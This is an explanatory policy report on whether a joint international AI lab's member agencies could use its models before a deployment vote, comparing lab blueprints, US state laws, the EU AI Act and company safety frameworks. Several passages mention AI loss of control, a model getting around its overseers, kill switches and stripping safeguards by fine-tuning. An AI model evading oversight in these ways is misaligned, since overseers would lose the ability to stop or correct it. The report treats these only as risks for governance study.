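# Member governments' access to models built by a joint international AI lab

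## What a joint AI lab would be, and what its members would get

A joint international AI lab is a proposed organisation in which several governments would together fund, own and oversee the training of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable that exist at the time. No such lab exists. What does exist is a handful of blueprints, whose authors like to borrow a name from an older joint project: "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker, or "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that a group of governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do.)

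By 2023, shortly before detailed proposals for a joint lab appeared, researchers were discussing an international partnership that would build or buy frontier models and share them with its members. Access would reward states that accepted common rules. The researchers also recognized that sharing general-purpose models with many states would spread the dangerous uses along with the useful ones.

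The usual reason for building a joint lab is cost. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that one leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster it runs on will cost about $20 billion. They ask readers to treat these figures with caution. They also estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, though a group of them might keep some freedom of choice.

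Proposals for a joint lab differ on which countries should be members. Abecassis and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership of what they call bridge powers, countries with substantial AI talent and hardware but not enough of either to succeed alone. In *Building CERN for AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose including the European Union and its neighbours, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other designs centre on the United States and its allies. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a single lab backed by both the United States and China. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) discuss the design questions in *A Joint International AI Lab*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian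 think tank.

So far, governments have only made speeches and statements. In October 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). A few weeks earlier, 22 political leaders had signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and perhaps a new institution under the United Nations. That institution would set standards and verify compliance, but it would not train models.

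### Why release would take a bigger majority

Designers of a lab with several owners mostly want two rules for making decisions, one that is easy to meet for daily business and one that is harder to meet for the few decisions that could do lasting damage. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most explicit version and ends with a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the note as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications.

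In the draft, members vote in proportion to their share of the lab's equity, and the United States holds 52%. It could pass most decisions alone, since they need a simple majority of the vote share, but it would need other members' support for major decisions, which require two-thirds. Major decisions include "when to deploy a model," the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it), the choice of the company that does the development work, the limits on the model's values, and amendments to the treaty. A model must pass a special vote, the deployment vote, before its release.

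Forethought gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The summary of the proposal requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the vote share, while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The founding-member requirement makes a large difference to a small founder such as New Zealand, because it counts each founder equally and New Zealand's equity would give it almost no influence.

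Forethought gives political reasons for having two voting rules. A simple majority lets the US settle most things itself, which keeps the project quick and acceptable to the Americans. The higher threshold puts "meaningful constraints on US power" in the decisions where other countries would worry most about a single country being in control.

A second common reason is that some harm can't be undone. Once weights are public, anyone can copy them, and members can't recall them by voting. Even if people can use a model only through a website, someone may learn something dangerous from it before its owner withdraws it. The preamble of Forethought's draft therefore defines a safe model as one that its builders have tested extensively against loss of control and that cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as new biological weapons. Petropoulos and colleagues write that the stakes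 of a large release may grow so high that the lab will need more oversight than it started with.

A high voting threshold lets a minority block a release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers several voting systems for a US-led project with allies and finds that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He concludes that such a project would probably not vote at all. Instead, the US government would decide after notifying and consulting its partners, who could complain or leave. Abecassis and colleagues also worry that consensus would be slow. They call for members to oversee an appointed leadership that is free to act, and they propose no vote on deployment.

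How much this delay matters depends on whether anyone outside the lab can release comparable models. Members of Forethought's project would agree to ban all frontier training runs elsewhere, so if the ban held, nobody else could offer a model like the one withheld. The middle-power lab that Abecassis and colleagues describe would face American and Chinese competitors that keep releasing models whatever its members decide. Withholding a model would hurt this lab more and protect fewer people, since anyone refused its model could buy a rival's. The case for a demanding deployment vote is therefore much weaker for this lab than for a near-monopoly.

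A joint lab would also need a way to halt, meaning to suspend training, deployment or both for a time. Forethought thinks that the ability to pause for even a few months could be "hugely valuable", and would fit the lab's data centres with kill switches within reach of the leaders of every founding member. It is unclear whether one leader could use the switch without the others. The draft treaty does not mention switches or list a halt among the major decisions, and decisions not on that list need only a simple majority. Read literally, the treaty would therefore let the United States call or refuse a halt by itself, unless the members treated the halt as a way of enforcing the lab's agreements, which is on the list.

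### What the proposals offer to members

A government that pays billions towards a frontier model will presumably want to use it, and its tax office, hospitals, army and intelligence service could all do so. Yet most of the blueprints cover member access, meaning use of the lab's models by a member government's agencies, in a sentence or a footnote.

Forethought's draft treaty gives members very little access to the lab's models. Countries outside the lab are "in good standing" if they have not trained a very large model without the lab's permission and have not attacked a member. These countries get a share of the profits, some promises about their sovereignty, and the chance to buy API access to the models that the lab has chosen to open up. (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers.) Members get all of this, plus a return in proportion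 to their investment, influence over decisions, and the ability to buy the most advanced chips. None of these additional benefits is a right to use a model. The treaty contains nothing on defence, intelligence, public services or the use of models before release.

That omission would matter because members also promise not to train any model, without the lab's approval, using more than 10^27 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic that goes into training. A member's cyber agency could not bypass the joint lab by asking a domestic company for a larger model. A government expected to give up that option in return for a vote, a dividend and some chips would probably ask for more before ratifying.

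The draft also does not define deployment. It lists the release of weights as a separate major decision, so "deploy" must cover at least some things short of that, such as opening an API to paying customers. The draft does not make clear whether giving a single agency a single account would count.

Abecassis and colleagues, by contrast, promise members a great deal. Members' companies would have "guaranteed, cheap access" to the joint models. Governments would gain stronger military capabilities, systems they could trust with sensitive work, and better public services. Abecassis and colleagues object that foreign suppliers can currently cut customers off, and they argue that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not rest on systems to which someone can revoke legal access. That argument is also a problem for any joint lab with a deployment vote and a power to halt, since other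 states could use either to withhold a model from a member.

They leave it to the founders to decide how members would get access to the models. An endnote lists the options: the partnership could license the models, have a central body deploy them and give members access, release them openly, or combine these. For illustration, they assume licensing. Another note raises the possibility that members' rights and access would scale with what they contribute, whether money, computers, data or people. The "guaranteed" access would then be stronger for some members than for others.

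Petropoulos and colleagues have the most worked-out scheme, and it changes with the danger of the model:

- At first the lab would publish its models openly, so that small firms could build on them without the cost of training.
- When a model became too risky for that, the lab would license the weights, under security conditions, to qualified firms that help to fund its programmes.
- For models that raise extreme security concerns, the lab would keep the weights and run the model itself, selling the use of it as a service through a new product team.

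The customers in this scheme are companies, while governments get access through membership. Full members would pay more, vote, and get access to models from the lab's upper security tier. Partial members would get only less sensitive things, such as products that run in the cloud. Independent experts would propose significant decisions on "dissemination", and a board of the members' political representatives would approve them, with a weighted supermajority required for major decisions. The blueprint does not settle whether full members would get access to a model before or after the board votes on its release.

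Belfield models a US-led project on the F-35 fighter jet programme. The United States led that programme, allies helped fund it, and three tiers of partnership determined how much technology each ally received, how far its firms could bid for work, and its place in the queue for jets. He thinks this is a better comparison than CERN because frontier AI has significant military uses and particle physics does not. In his model, the US government would have first access and the largest defence benefit, while allies would have limited access. Allies might not like these terms. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no part in its decisions, and that the United States refused to share the bomb with them after the war.

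Public AI (2025) presents the proposed "Airbus for AI" as an international, public-private frontier lab with open infrastructure, and an article in the Taipei Times (2025) adds that its base models would be open source and free to all. The lab could then give its members privileged access to a model only in the weeks or months between the end of training and release, because everyone would have it once it was published.

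### Four ways for a government to use a model

Member governments could get different kinds of access, and the kind they get affects how much control the lab keeps. The most important differences are in who holds the weights, who sees the logs, and who can switch off use. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without asking anyone. Whoever sees the logs, which record requests and answers, knows what people are doing with the model. A halt can be enforced only if someone is able to switch off use.

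| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who sees the logs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: lab staff run the model and send the agency the result | The lab | The lab; the agency sees only its own results | The lab, by turning down the next request |
| Hosted access: agency staff send requests to a model on the lab's computers | The lab | The lab, unless the agreement hides the content from it | The lab, by closing the account |
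| Weights on the government's own machines | The lab and the government | The government | The government; the lab only through a licence or a technical lock that it built in beforehand |
| Seconded staff: agency employees work inside the lab | The lab | The lab, though not what the employees report home | The lab, by ending the secondment |

A member government that gets only outputs sends the lab a request and receives the results. For example, an agency might submit a program's code and get back a list of the weaknesses in it. This is slow, and the agency has to send another request each time it wants to follow up a hunch. It also has to tell the lab's staff, who may come from a dozen countries, exactly what it is worried about.

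Hosted access removes the wait, because agency staff send their own requests to a model running in the lab's data centre. This is Belfield's first option for the allied project, where users in every participating country would go through one central API. He likes it for its security, since weights that stay in the data centre are harder to steal. The lab can also keep its safeguards (the filters, refusals and monitoring that limit what users can do). But secrecy remains a problem, because requests may be sensitive and they pass through the lab's machines.

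The lab would also need enough inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model rather than train it. Abecassis and colleagues plan mainly for training and note that the cost of use grows with the number of users in each country. If hosted capacity ran short, someone would have to ration it among the members.

Forethought would put half of the data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, so a hosted model might run on the territory of the government using it and depend on that government's police and power supply. The right-hand column of the table holds only if the lab controls its data centres. Forethought wants kill switches in case the lab loses that control, and the example in the note is the United States seizing the data centres after the project has built AGI.

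Holding the weights gives a government the most freedom. In Belfield's second option, the project would securely transfer them to licensed private companies or public agencies in each participating country. These bodies could fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) and offer it to users at home. An agency with its own copy can run the model without a connection to the lab, keep its requests secret, and keep using the model if the lab or the alliance falls apart. It can also copy the weights or remove the safeguards through further training.

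Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, and says that the licensed bodies would need similar monitoring to catch copying and dangerous fine-tuning. The comparison makes this monitoring look a little easier than it would be, because inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but a government that copies a model file still has the original to show them.

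Two of the blueprints would make this form of access rare for the strongest models. Petropoulos and colleagues would stop licensing weights once a model raises extreme security concerns, and those are the models that a cyber or intelligence agency would most want on its own machines. Forethought would encrypt the weights and split them among the founding members, if this is technically feasible, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. No member could then secretly take a working copy. But once the lab has decrypted the weights to run the model, it would have to rely on ordinary security and its own rules about who may use the model.

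Seconded staff are the least conspicuous form of access. Abecassis and colleagues list talent among the things members could contribute, and Petropoulos and colleagues expect scientists and engineers to carry techniques back to their home institutions. Neither group is discussing espionage, but an employee of a national cyber agency on a two-year loan to the lab may have full use of the newest model. Her work would look like internal use, meaning use of a model inside the organisation that built it, even if she picks her tasks with her home agency in mind. She will still know what she found after the lab ends the loan and cancels her password.

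### A cyber agency asks before the vote

A simple case shows what the rules don't cover. Suppose a joint lab has finished training a model, and its testers have found it unusually good at spotting flaws in software. The members want time to read the test results, so the vote on deploying the model is two months away.

The national cyber agency of one member, which protects government networks and hospitals, asks to use the model now. It has reason to hurry, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes leaps in AI models that are making middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity. Only ten analysts, all with security clearance, would get hosted access. They would use the model to find flaws in the software that the country's hospitals run, and fix them before an attacker finds them. The public would have no access to the model, the weights would stay where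 they are, and the lab would log every request.

A second member objects. Its own hospitals run much of the same software, and nothing obliges the agency to share the flaws it finds, which it could exploit instead of patching. The tests are also unfinished, and the second member doesn't want a live hospital network to be where people first learn how the model behaves on one. A third member doesn't object in principle but wants ten accounts of its own.

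Under the lab's rules, deployment needs a two-thirds vote and ordinary business needs a simple majority, but the rules don't specify whether giving a member government access to a model counts as deployment. If hosted access for ten analysts at a member's agency is deployment, the director has to refuse it until the vote, and a halt on deployment would close the analysts' accounts along with everyone else's. If it isn't, a simple majority could approve the access, or perhaps the director could approve it alone, and the agency might keep using the model during a halt.

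## How laws and company policies define deployment

No law defines deployment for a lab that several governments own. But legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have had to decide when an AI company's handling of a model triggers legal duties, and the drafters of a joint lab's founding treaty will probably look at their wording first. The wording they copy will determine whether the ten analysts can have their accounts before the vote.

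Deploying a model has milder consequences under these laws than it would in a joint lab. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a company in California "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an old one must publish a report, including the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. The company does not need anyone's permission to deploy. If California's definition of deployment were slightly too narrow, the public would miss a report, whereas the same definition in a joint lab would cause its members to miss a vote.

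### American state laws

Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets "a third party" use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The one exception is giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so a company can give an unreleased model to outside testers before it publishes anything.

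Under this definition, giving a third party access to a model would count as deployment, even if only one customer has an account. The third party doesn't have to pay or hold the weights. A model used only by the developer's own staff is not deployed, whatever they use it for.

New York's law regulates developers' internal use of their models without counting that use as deployment. The rules apply to large developers, meaning those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it reviews the risks before deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the people overseeing it. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, the developer must send officials a summary of its assessments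 of catastrophic risk from internal use.

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 define deployment much as New York's law does. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions in the three laws "nearly identical", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise finds that Illinois closely followed the other two states. The California and Illinois laws also have separate provisions on internal use. California's developers must publish how they govern it, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes a similar duty in Illinois alongside the duty to report before deploying. California's law is already in force. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the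 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes, and New York's takes effect on the same day.

None of the three states wrote its law with a government-owned lab in mind. New York's act applies to a "frontier developer", which must be a "person". The definition of a person includes companies, partnerships and joint ventures, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a lab that states set up by treaty would probably fall outside it. The lab's status would be less clear if the founders registered it as an ordinary company with governments as shareholders, because the definition also lists corporations.

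### The European Union's AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines more than sixty terms, but "deployment" isn't one of them. The Act's duties depend mostly on two events that Article 3 does define, "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

The EU AI Act defines placing on the market as "the first making available of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" in the EU. Making available means supplying the system or model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the customer pays nothing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* lists examples from the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, including offering a model through an API or cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Hosted access and a transfer of weights would therefore both qualify, as long as the supply is commercial.

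Under the EU AI Act, a provider puts an AI system into service by supplying it "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" in the EU for its intended purpose. The main difference from the American laws is that this covers "own use", so an organisation that builds a system and starts working with it has put it into service even if nobody else ever uses it. A deployer can be a person, a company or a "public authority, agency or other body using an AI system under its authority", which includes a national cyber agency. Only private, non-professional use falls outside the definition.

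EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these definitions. The amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) changes only one definition in Article 3, that of a safety component, and adds two definitions for smaller companies.

The rule on own use has a gap. It doesn't cover models, because under the Act only a system can be put into service. A general-purpose model is the trained core, and a system is something usable that a company builds on it, such as a chat service.

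The EU AI Act addresses companies' internal use of their models partly in Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Under the recital, the Act's duties don't apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to anything it supplies to others, and when the use doesn't affect people's rights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

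The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's relevant obligations. The Act links systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a joint lab would exist largely to build models with such capabilities.

How far the Act applies to a developer's internal use of its models is still unsettled. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exclusion for research and testing as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. It also concedes that how the Act treats general-purpose models used internally is uncertain.

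Four exclusions could matter to a joint lab. The version current at the end of July 2026 is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

- The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body is doing it. It also leaves the member states' own powers over national security untouched.
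- It doesn't apply to international organisations, or to the authorities of non-EU countries, when they use AI systems under agreements for "law enforcement and judicial cooperation" with the EU or its member states and protect fundamental rights adequately.
- It doesn't apply to systems or models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Testing in real-world conditions doesn't benefit from this exclusion.

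A joint lab might well be an international organisation, but the second exclusion covers such organisations only for one kind of cooperation, and only when they use AI systems. In the cyber-agency case, the lab would be supplying one. Public ownership doesn't by itself exempt a lab either, since under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 23*, the Act applies to the EU's own institutions when they act as providers or deployers.

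### Company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and protections the company will apply to its models. The American laws now require such documents from large developers, but these companies already had them and wrote their own definitions.

In mid to late 2025, all three companies' policies treated at least some internal use as deployment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied its deployment standards to the company's employees as well as outside users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered deployments of significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), even if only OpenAI's staff would use them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

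So an engineer who moved from one of these companies to a joint lab might call the lab's own use of a new model "internal deployment", while a New York lawyer would say the lab hadn't deployed it. They might not notice the disagreement until it affected a vote.

Company frameworks are a weaker guide than statutes because a company can rewrite its own framework. New York's act will require a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, but it won't require anyone outside the company to agree. A joint lab's founders would find it much harder to fix a bad definition, since amending the treaty in Forethought's draft takes a two-thirds vote.

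### Draft treaties

Treaty drafters have so far mostly used the word "deployment" without defining it, both in Forethought's draft and in proposed treaties to ban or limit advanced AI.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have states promise not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. It appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The article on definitions defines training runs, AI chips and chip clusters, but not deployment. The omission does little harm because the treaty would ban even building superintelligence, so the exact point of deployment doesn't matter.

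*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold of computing power, initially 10^24 operations. The paper doesn't define deployment either, but it lists deployment alongside transfer and use, so the term presumably means something different from both. The cyber agency's lawyers could dispute whether ten accounts were deployment, but it would make no difference, because the treaty would also forbid use.

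*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training and on some research while letting people keep using current AI. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. That check would not help a joint lab distinguish an analyst's request from a tester's, because both run a finished model on the lab's chips.

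### Four tests for the cyber agency

Four different tests are at work in these definitions, and they don't agree about the analysts.

Under the American laws, whether a model has been deployed depends mainly on who receives it. The analysts work for a different organisation from the lab, but their government owns a share of the lab. Until someone decides whether a co-owner is a third party, it is unclear whether giving the analysts access counts as deployment.

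New York and the EU both treat evaluation more leniently than real work. The analysts would be doing real work, since they want to find flaws in hospital software and fix them. They would also learn how good the model is at the job, but only as a by-product, and New York's exception requires evaluation to be the primary purpose. The agency would have a better claim to the exception if it first ran the model on old software with known flaws and compared the results. In the EU, even a genuine test on a live hospital network would fall outside the exclusion for work before release, because it would be testing in real-world conditions. It would also count as putting the system into service unless it met the Act's conditions for supervised trials.

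Under the EU guidelines on internal use, effects outside the lab also matter. Even if the agency were legally part of the lab, its analysts would be using the model to protect hospitals, which are third parties. The Commission's wording would cover this use if the model were essential to that service. The agency could argue that it isn't essential, because its analysts found flaws without the model last year and could do so again, though more slowly. It would have a harder time arguing that the work didn't affect anyone's rights if a faulty fix made patients' records unavailable.

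The EU defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", so the test is control. The lab would host the model, but the agency would decide which software to search and what to do with each flaw, so the agency would be the deployer. If the lab's staff ran the model and sent the agency only a list of flaws, the lab would be the user. It is doubtful that the lab would then have made the model available to a third party in New York's sense, even though the hospitals would get the same fixes. Under EU law, though, it would have put a system into service for its own use.

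The table gives the results, assuming for the American rows that the act's wording applies to the joint lab and for the EU rows that the agency belongs to an EU country.

| Definition | Would the analysts' accounts count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| New York: "deploy" (California and Illinois nearly the same) | Yes, if the agency is a third party. If not, they are internal use | Whether a co-owner is a third party |
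| New York: exception for developing or evaluating | The exception doesn't apply | The main purpose is to fix hospital software |
| EU: placing on the market | Uncertain | Whether supply to a member is commercial, or the model is essential to the service for hospitals |
| EU: putting into service | Yes | Supply to the agency and the lab's own use both qualify |
| EU: deployer | The agency is one | The analysts choose the tasks |
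| EU: exclusion for work before release | The exclusion doesn't apply | The analysts do live work, not laboratory tests |
| EU: exclusion for international organisations | The exclusion probably doesn't apply | The work isn't law enforcement or judicial cooperation |
| EU: exclusion for national security | The system is in service, but the Act may not apply | Whether protecting hospitals is exclusively national security |
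| Company frameworks of 2025 | Yes, if the agency is an outside user. If not, probably under Anthropic's, and less clearly under OpenAI's and Google's | How much internal use each company covered |
| Draft treaties | No answer, though Miotti's would ban the use anyway | Deployment has no definition |

A founder who wanted the analysts to wait for the vote would do best to copy the definition of "putting into service", since it applies in the same way whether the agency is inside or outside the lab. A founder who wanted them to start immediately would do best to copy New York's definition and add that members are not third parties.

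### Whether a member is a third party to its own lab

New York's act doesn't define "third party". Most AI companies hardly need a definition, since it's obvious that their customers are third parties and their employees aren't. It's less clear whether a government is a third party when it helped pay for the lab, sits on its board and wants an account.

Company law suggests that a member government is a third party to the joint lab, because a company and its shareholders are separate legal persons. Someone who owns a tenth of a car maker still has to buy a car from it. A treaty would normally give the joint lab its own legal personality, so a member's cyber agency would be receiving the model from another body, and giving the agency accounts would count as deployment.

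In treaty law, by contrast, a third state is one that hasn't joined the treaty. Every member of the joint lab would be a party to its founding treaty, so a clause in that treaty about making models available to "a third party" could naturally mean non-members only. If the founders copied New York's definition word for word, moving it from a statute into a treaty might be enough to stop it from covering their own agencies. Both readings are plausible, and a member that wanted early access could adopt the treaty-law reading in good faith.

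New York's act also defines an "affiliate" of a company as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it. The act uses the term to add up a group's revenue, and it doesn't say that an affiliate can't be a third party. Governments couldn't be affiliates, because they aren't "persons" under the act. The lab's founders might well borrow the idea of control, though, and treat whoever controls the lab as inside it and everyone else as outside.

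Forethought's draft gives the United States a majority of the votes. If control determines who is an insider, the US cyber agency would be one and could use a new model at once, while the agency of a small founder such as New Zealand would be an outsider and have to wait for the vote. The small founders would probably not sign a treaty that stated this openly, but they might sign one that had the same effect through a cross-reference to a definition of control.

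A rule that members aren't third parties doesn't settle which parts of a state count as the member. A state includes its cyber agency, its army, its tax office and, in many countries, its hospitals and schools. If all of them count, the lab could open accounts for millions of public employees without this counting as deployment. If only some do, the treaty has to list them. Contractors raise the same problem on a small scale, because two of the ten analysts might work for a private security firm. A founder could avoid these problems by defining a third party as anyone other than lab staff working under the director's instructions. An analyst on loan to the lab would then count as staff, at least until she began taking instructions from her own government.

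The EU's wording handles this better, but not perfectly. Putting a system into service covers both supply to others and own use, so it doesn't matter who owns the system. For models, ownership can still matter because the definition requires a commercial activity. A lab that charged its members a licence fee would look commercial. One that gave them access in return for their annual contributions might argue that it was distributing a common asset among its owners. The words "free of charge" in the definition wouldn't settle the matter, since they remove the need for payment but not for a commercial activity.

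### What a national security exclusion leaves out

Governments often ask for national security exceptions, and a joint lab's members would surely do so. The EU AI Act excludes national security uses, but its wording doesn't support the conclusion that these uses aren't deployment. A member's cyber agency could still cite the exclusion as a precedent for that conclusion.

The EU AI Act's security exclusion covers systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for security purposes. These systems are therefore already on the market or in use, but the Act doesn't regulate them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, which reprints the legislators' reasons, cites the treaty provision on national security and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military and defence activity. A joint lab's founding treaty would be public international law, so the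 EU's reasoning, if anything, leaves room for that treaty to regulate members' military use.

The exclusion also applies only to use "exclusively" for security purposes, and the analysts would be protecting civilian hospitals. According to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A hostile state's attack on a hospital could be a matter of national security, while a criminal gang's attack on the same hospital would look more like ordinary public security. The analysts are looking for a flaw that either could exploit, so they can't know in advance which it will be.

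The EU AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national security purposes depends on whether people supply or use a system exclusively for those purposes. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers for the public, instead describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for them. The difference matters for a joint lab because a general-purpose model isn't designed exclusively for anything. The Act's wording is the law, so the agency could use the exemption provided its analysts kept to security work, whereas under the Commission's summary it could hardly ever do so.

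The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, not AI models. The exclusions for scientific research and for work before release mention both, which suggests that the drafters left models out deliberately. The lab might therefore still owe duties under the Act for the underlying model, even if the agency's use of the system fell outside it. However, the Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the task, and a member state could argue that it had entrusted part of the task to the lab.

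New York's law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk, which it defines to exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Its definition of "deploy" has no such exception, so a company that opened accounts for an American federal agency would be deploying its model, even though its risk assessment could leave out the agency's lawful use. The exclusion wouldn't cover a Canadian or Japanese agency, because it applies only to the U.S. federal government.

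For a joint lab, the effect of a national security exception would depend on where the founders put it. If the whole treaty didn't apply to national security use, the analysts would escape the vote and any rules about logging, reporting accidents or stopping during a halt. If only the definition of deployment excluded national security use, the analysts would escape only the rules that mention deployment, and the lab could still keep its logs and require the agency to report an accident. In either case, under most drafts, the member asking for the accounts would decide whether patching a hospital's software counts as national security use.

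## Whether use by a member's agencies counts as deployment

Existing laws differ on whether use by the ten analysts counts as deployment, so the founders of a joint lab would have to decide what the deployment vote is for. The case for having the vote cover agency use starts from the harm a model can do to people who neither use it nor had a say in its use, while the case against starts from who the users are.

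The argument for counting agency use as deployment is short:

- The deployment vote exists because using a model exposes outsiders to its errors, to misuse, and to loss of control, which means the model doing things that the people in charge didn't want and can't stop.
- Use by a member's agencies exposes outsiders in the same ways.
- So a member's agencies need the vote before they can use the model.

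The argument against counting it has one more premise:

- The members own the lab, so their agencies' use is internal use.
- The users are few, and their governments have vetted them.
- Governments answer to their own parliaments and courts, which can stop abuses.
- So the agencies can start without a vote.

### What the vote should prevent

Forethought's draft treaty supports the claim that the vote protects outsiders, since its preamble defines a safe model in terms of loss of control and misuse. In that draft, the vote is also meant to limit the power of the largest member, which strengthens the case for applying the vote to agency use. A small founding member has more to fear from an American cyber agency with a model that no other government can use than from an American company's customer-service chatbot.

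If the vote is meant for harm that nobody can undo, agency use seems a poor candidate for it, because the lab can close ten accounts in a minute but can never recall published weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the same distinction but counts the first internal use of a newly trained model as potentially irreversible. It proposes that, in a hypothetical project run by the US government alone, a board of technical experts would take reversible decisions by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by supermajority. It notes that someone could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or its own developers could misuse it.

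Exposure alone can't be enough to trigger a vote, though, or the lab would need one for almost everything it does. A thief can steal weights during training, and testers have to run the model to produce the results that members want to read. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts much of this. She asks for a vote before training, after its first stage, before internal use, and whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe in a particular setting. That might suit a project with one owner and a standing board of experts, but a lab with nine founding governments would be voting constantly. The argument for covering agency use therefore also has to show that the exposure is large enough to justify a vote, which depends on the agency and what it does with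 the model.

### Ownership and the small circle of users

Members' ownership of the lab doesn't obviously make their agencies' use internal. In Forethought's draft, the organisation itself owns the models, and members only hold equity in it. Papers on companies' use of their own models also limit internal use to the organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls a use internal when the system is available "exclusively within the developing organization", and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) has nearly the same wording. A national cyber agency with its own minister and budget isn't within the lab. But its use doesn't fit the usual idea of external deployment very well either, because the International AI Safety Report, from which *AI Behind Closed Doors* takes its definition, divides external deployment into release to the public and release to private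 customers.

The founders could write a treaty that counts member governments as part of the developing organisation. But shared ownership is a weak reason for one member to go ahead alone, because the member that objected to the analysts' accounts also owns the model. Similarly, flat owners usually own a share of the roof, but they still need their neighbours' agreement to put a mast on it.

Even if use by a member's agencies counts as internal, it can have consequences as large as a customer's use. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often give their own staff versions of a model with fewer safeguards and access to more systems, and use those versions for higher-stakes work. Outsiders learn little about this, since there are no customers to complain and no journalists trying the product. Internal use can also begin long before a release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that OpenAI had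 GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Companies also keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. A cyber agency would probably ask for something similar, because a filter that blocks attacks on software also hinders analysts trying to confirm that a flaw is real.

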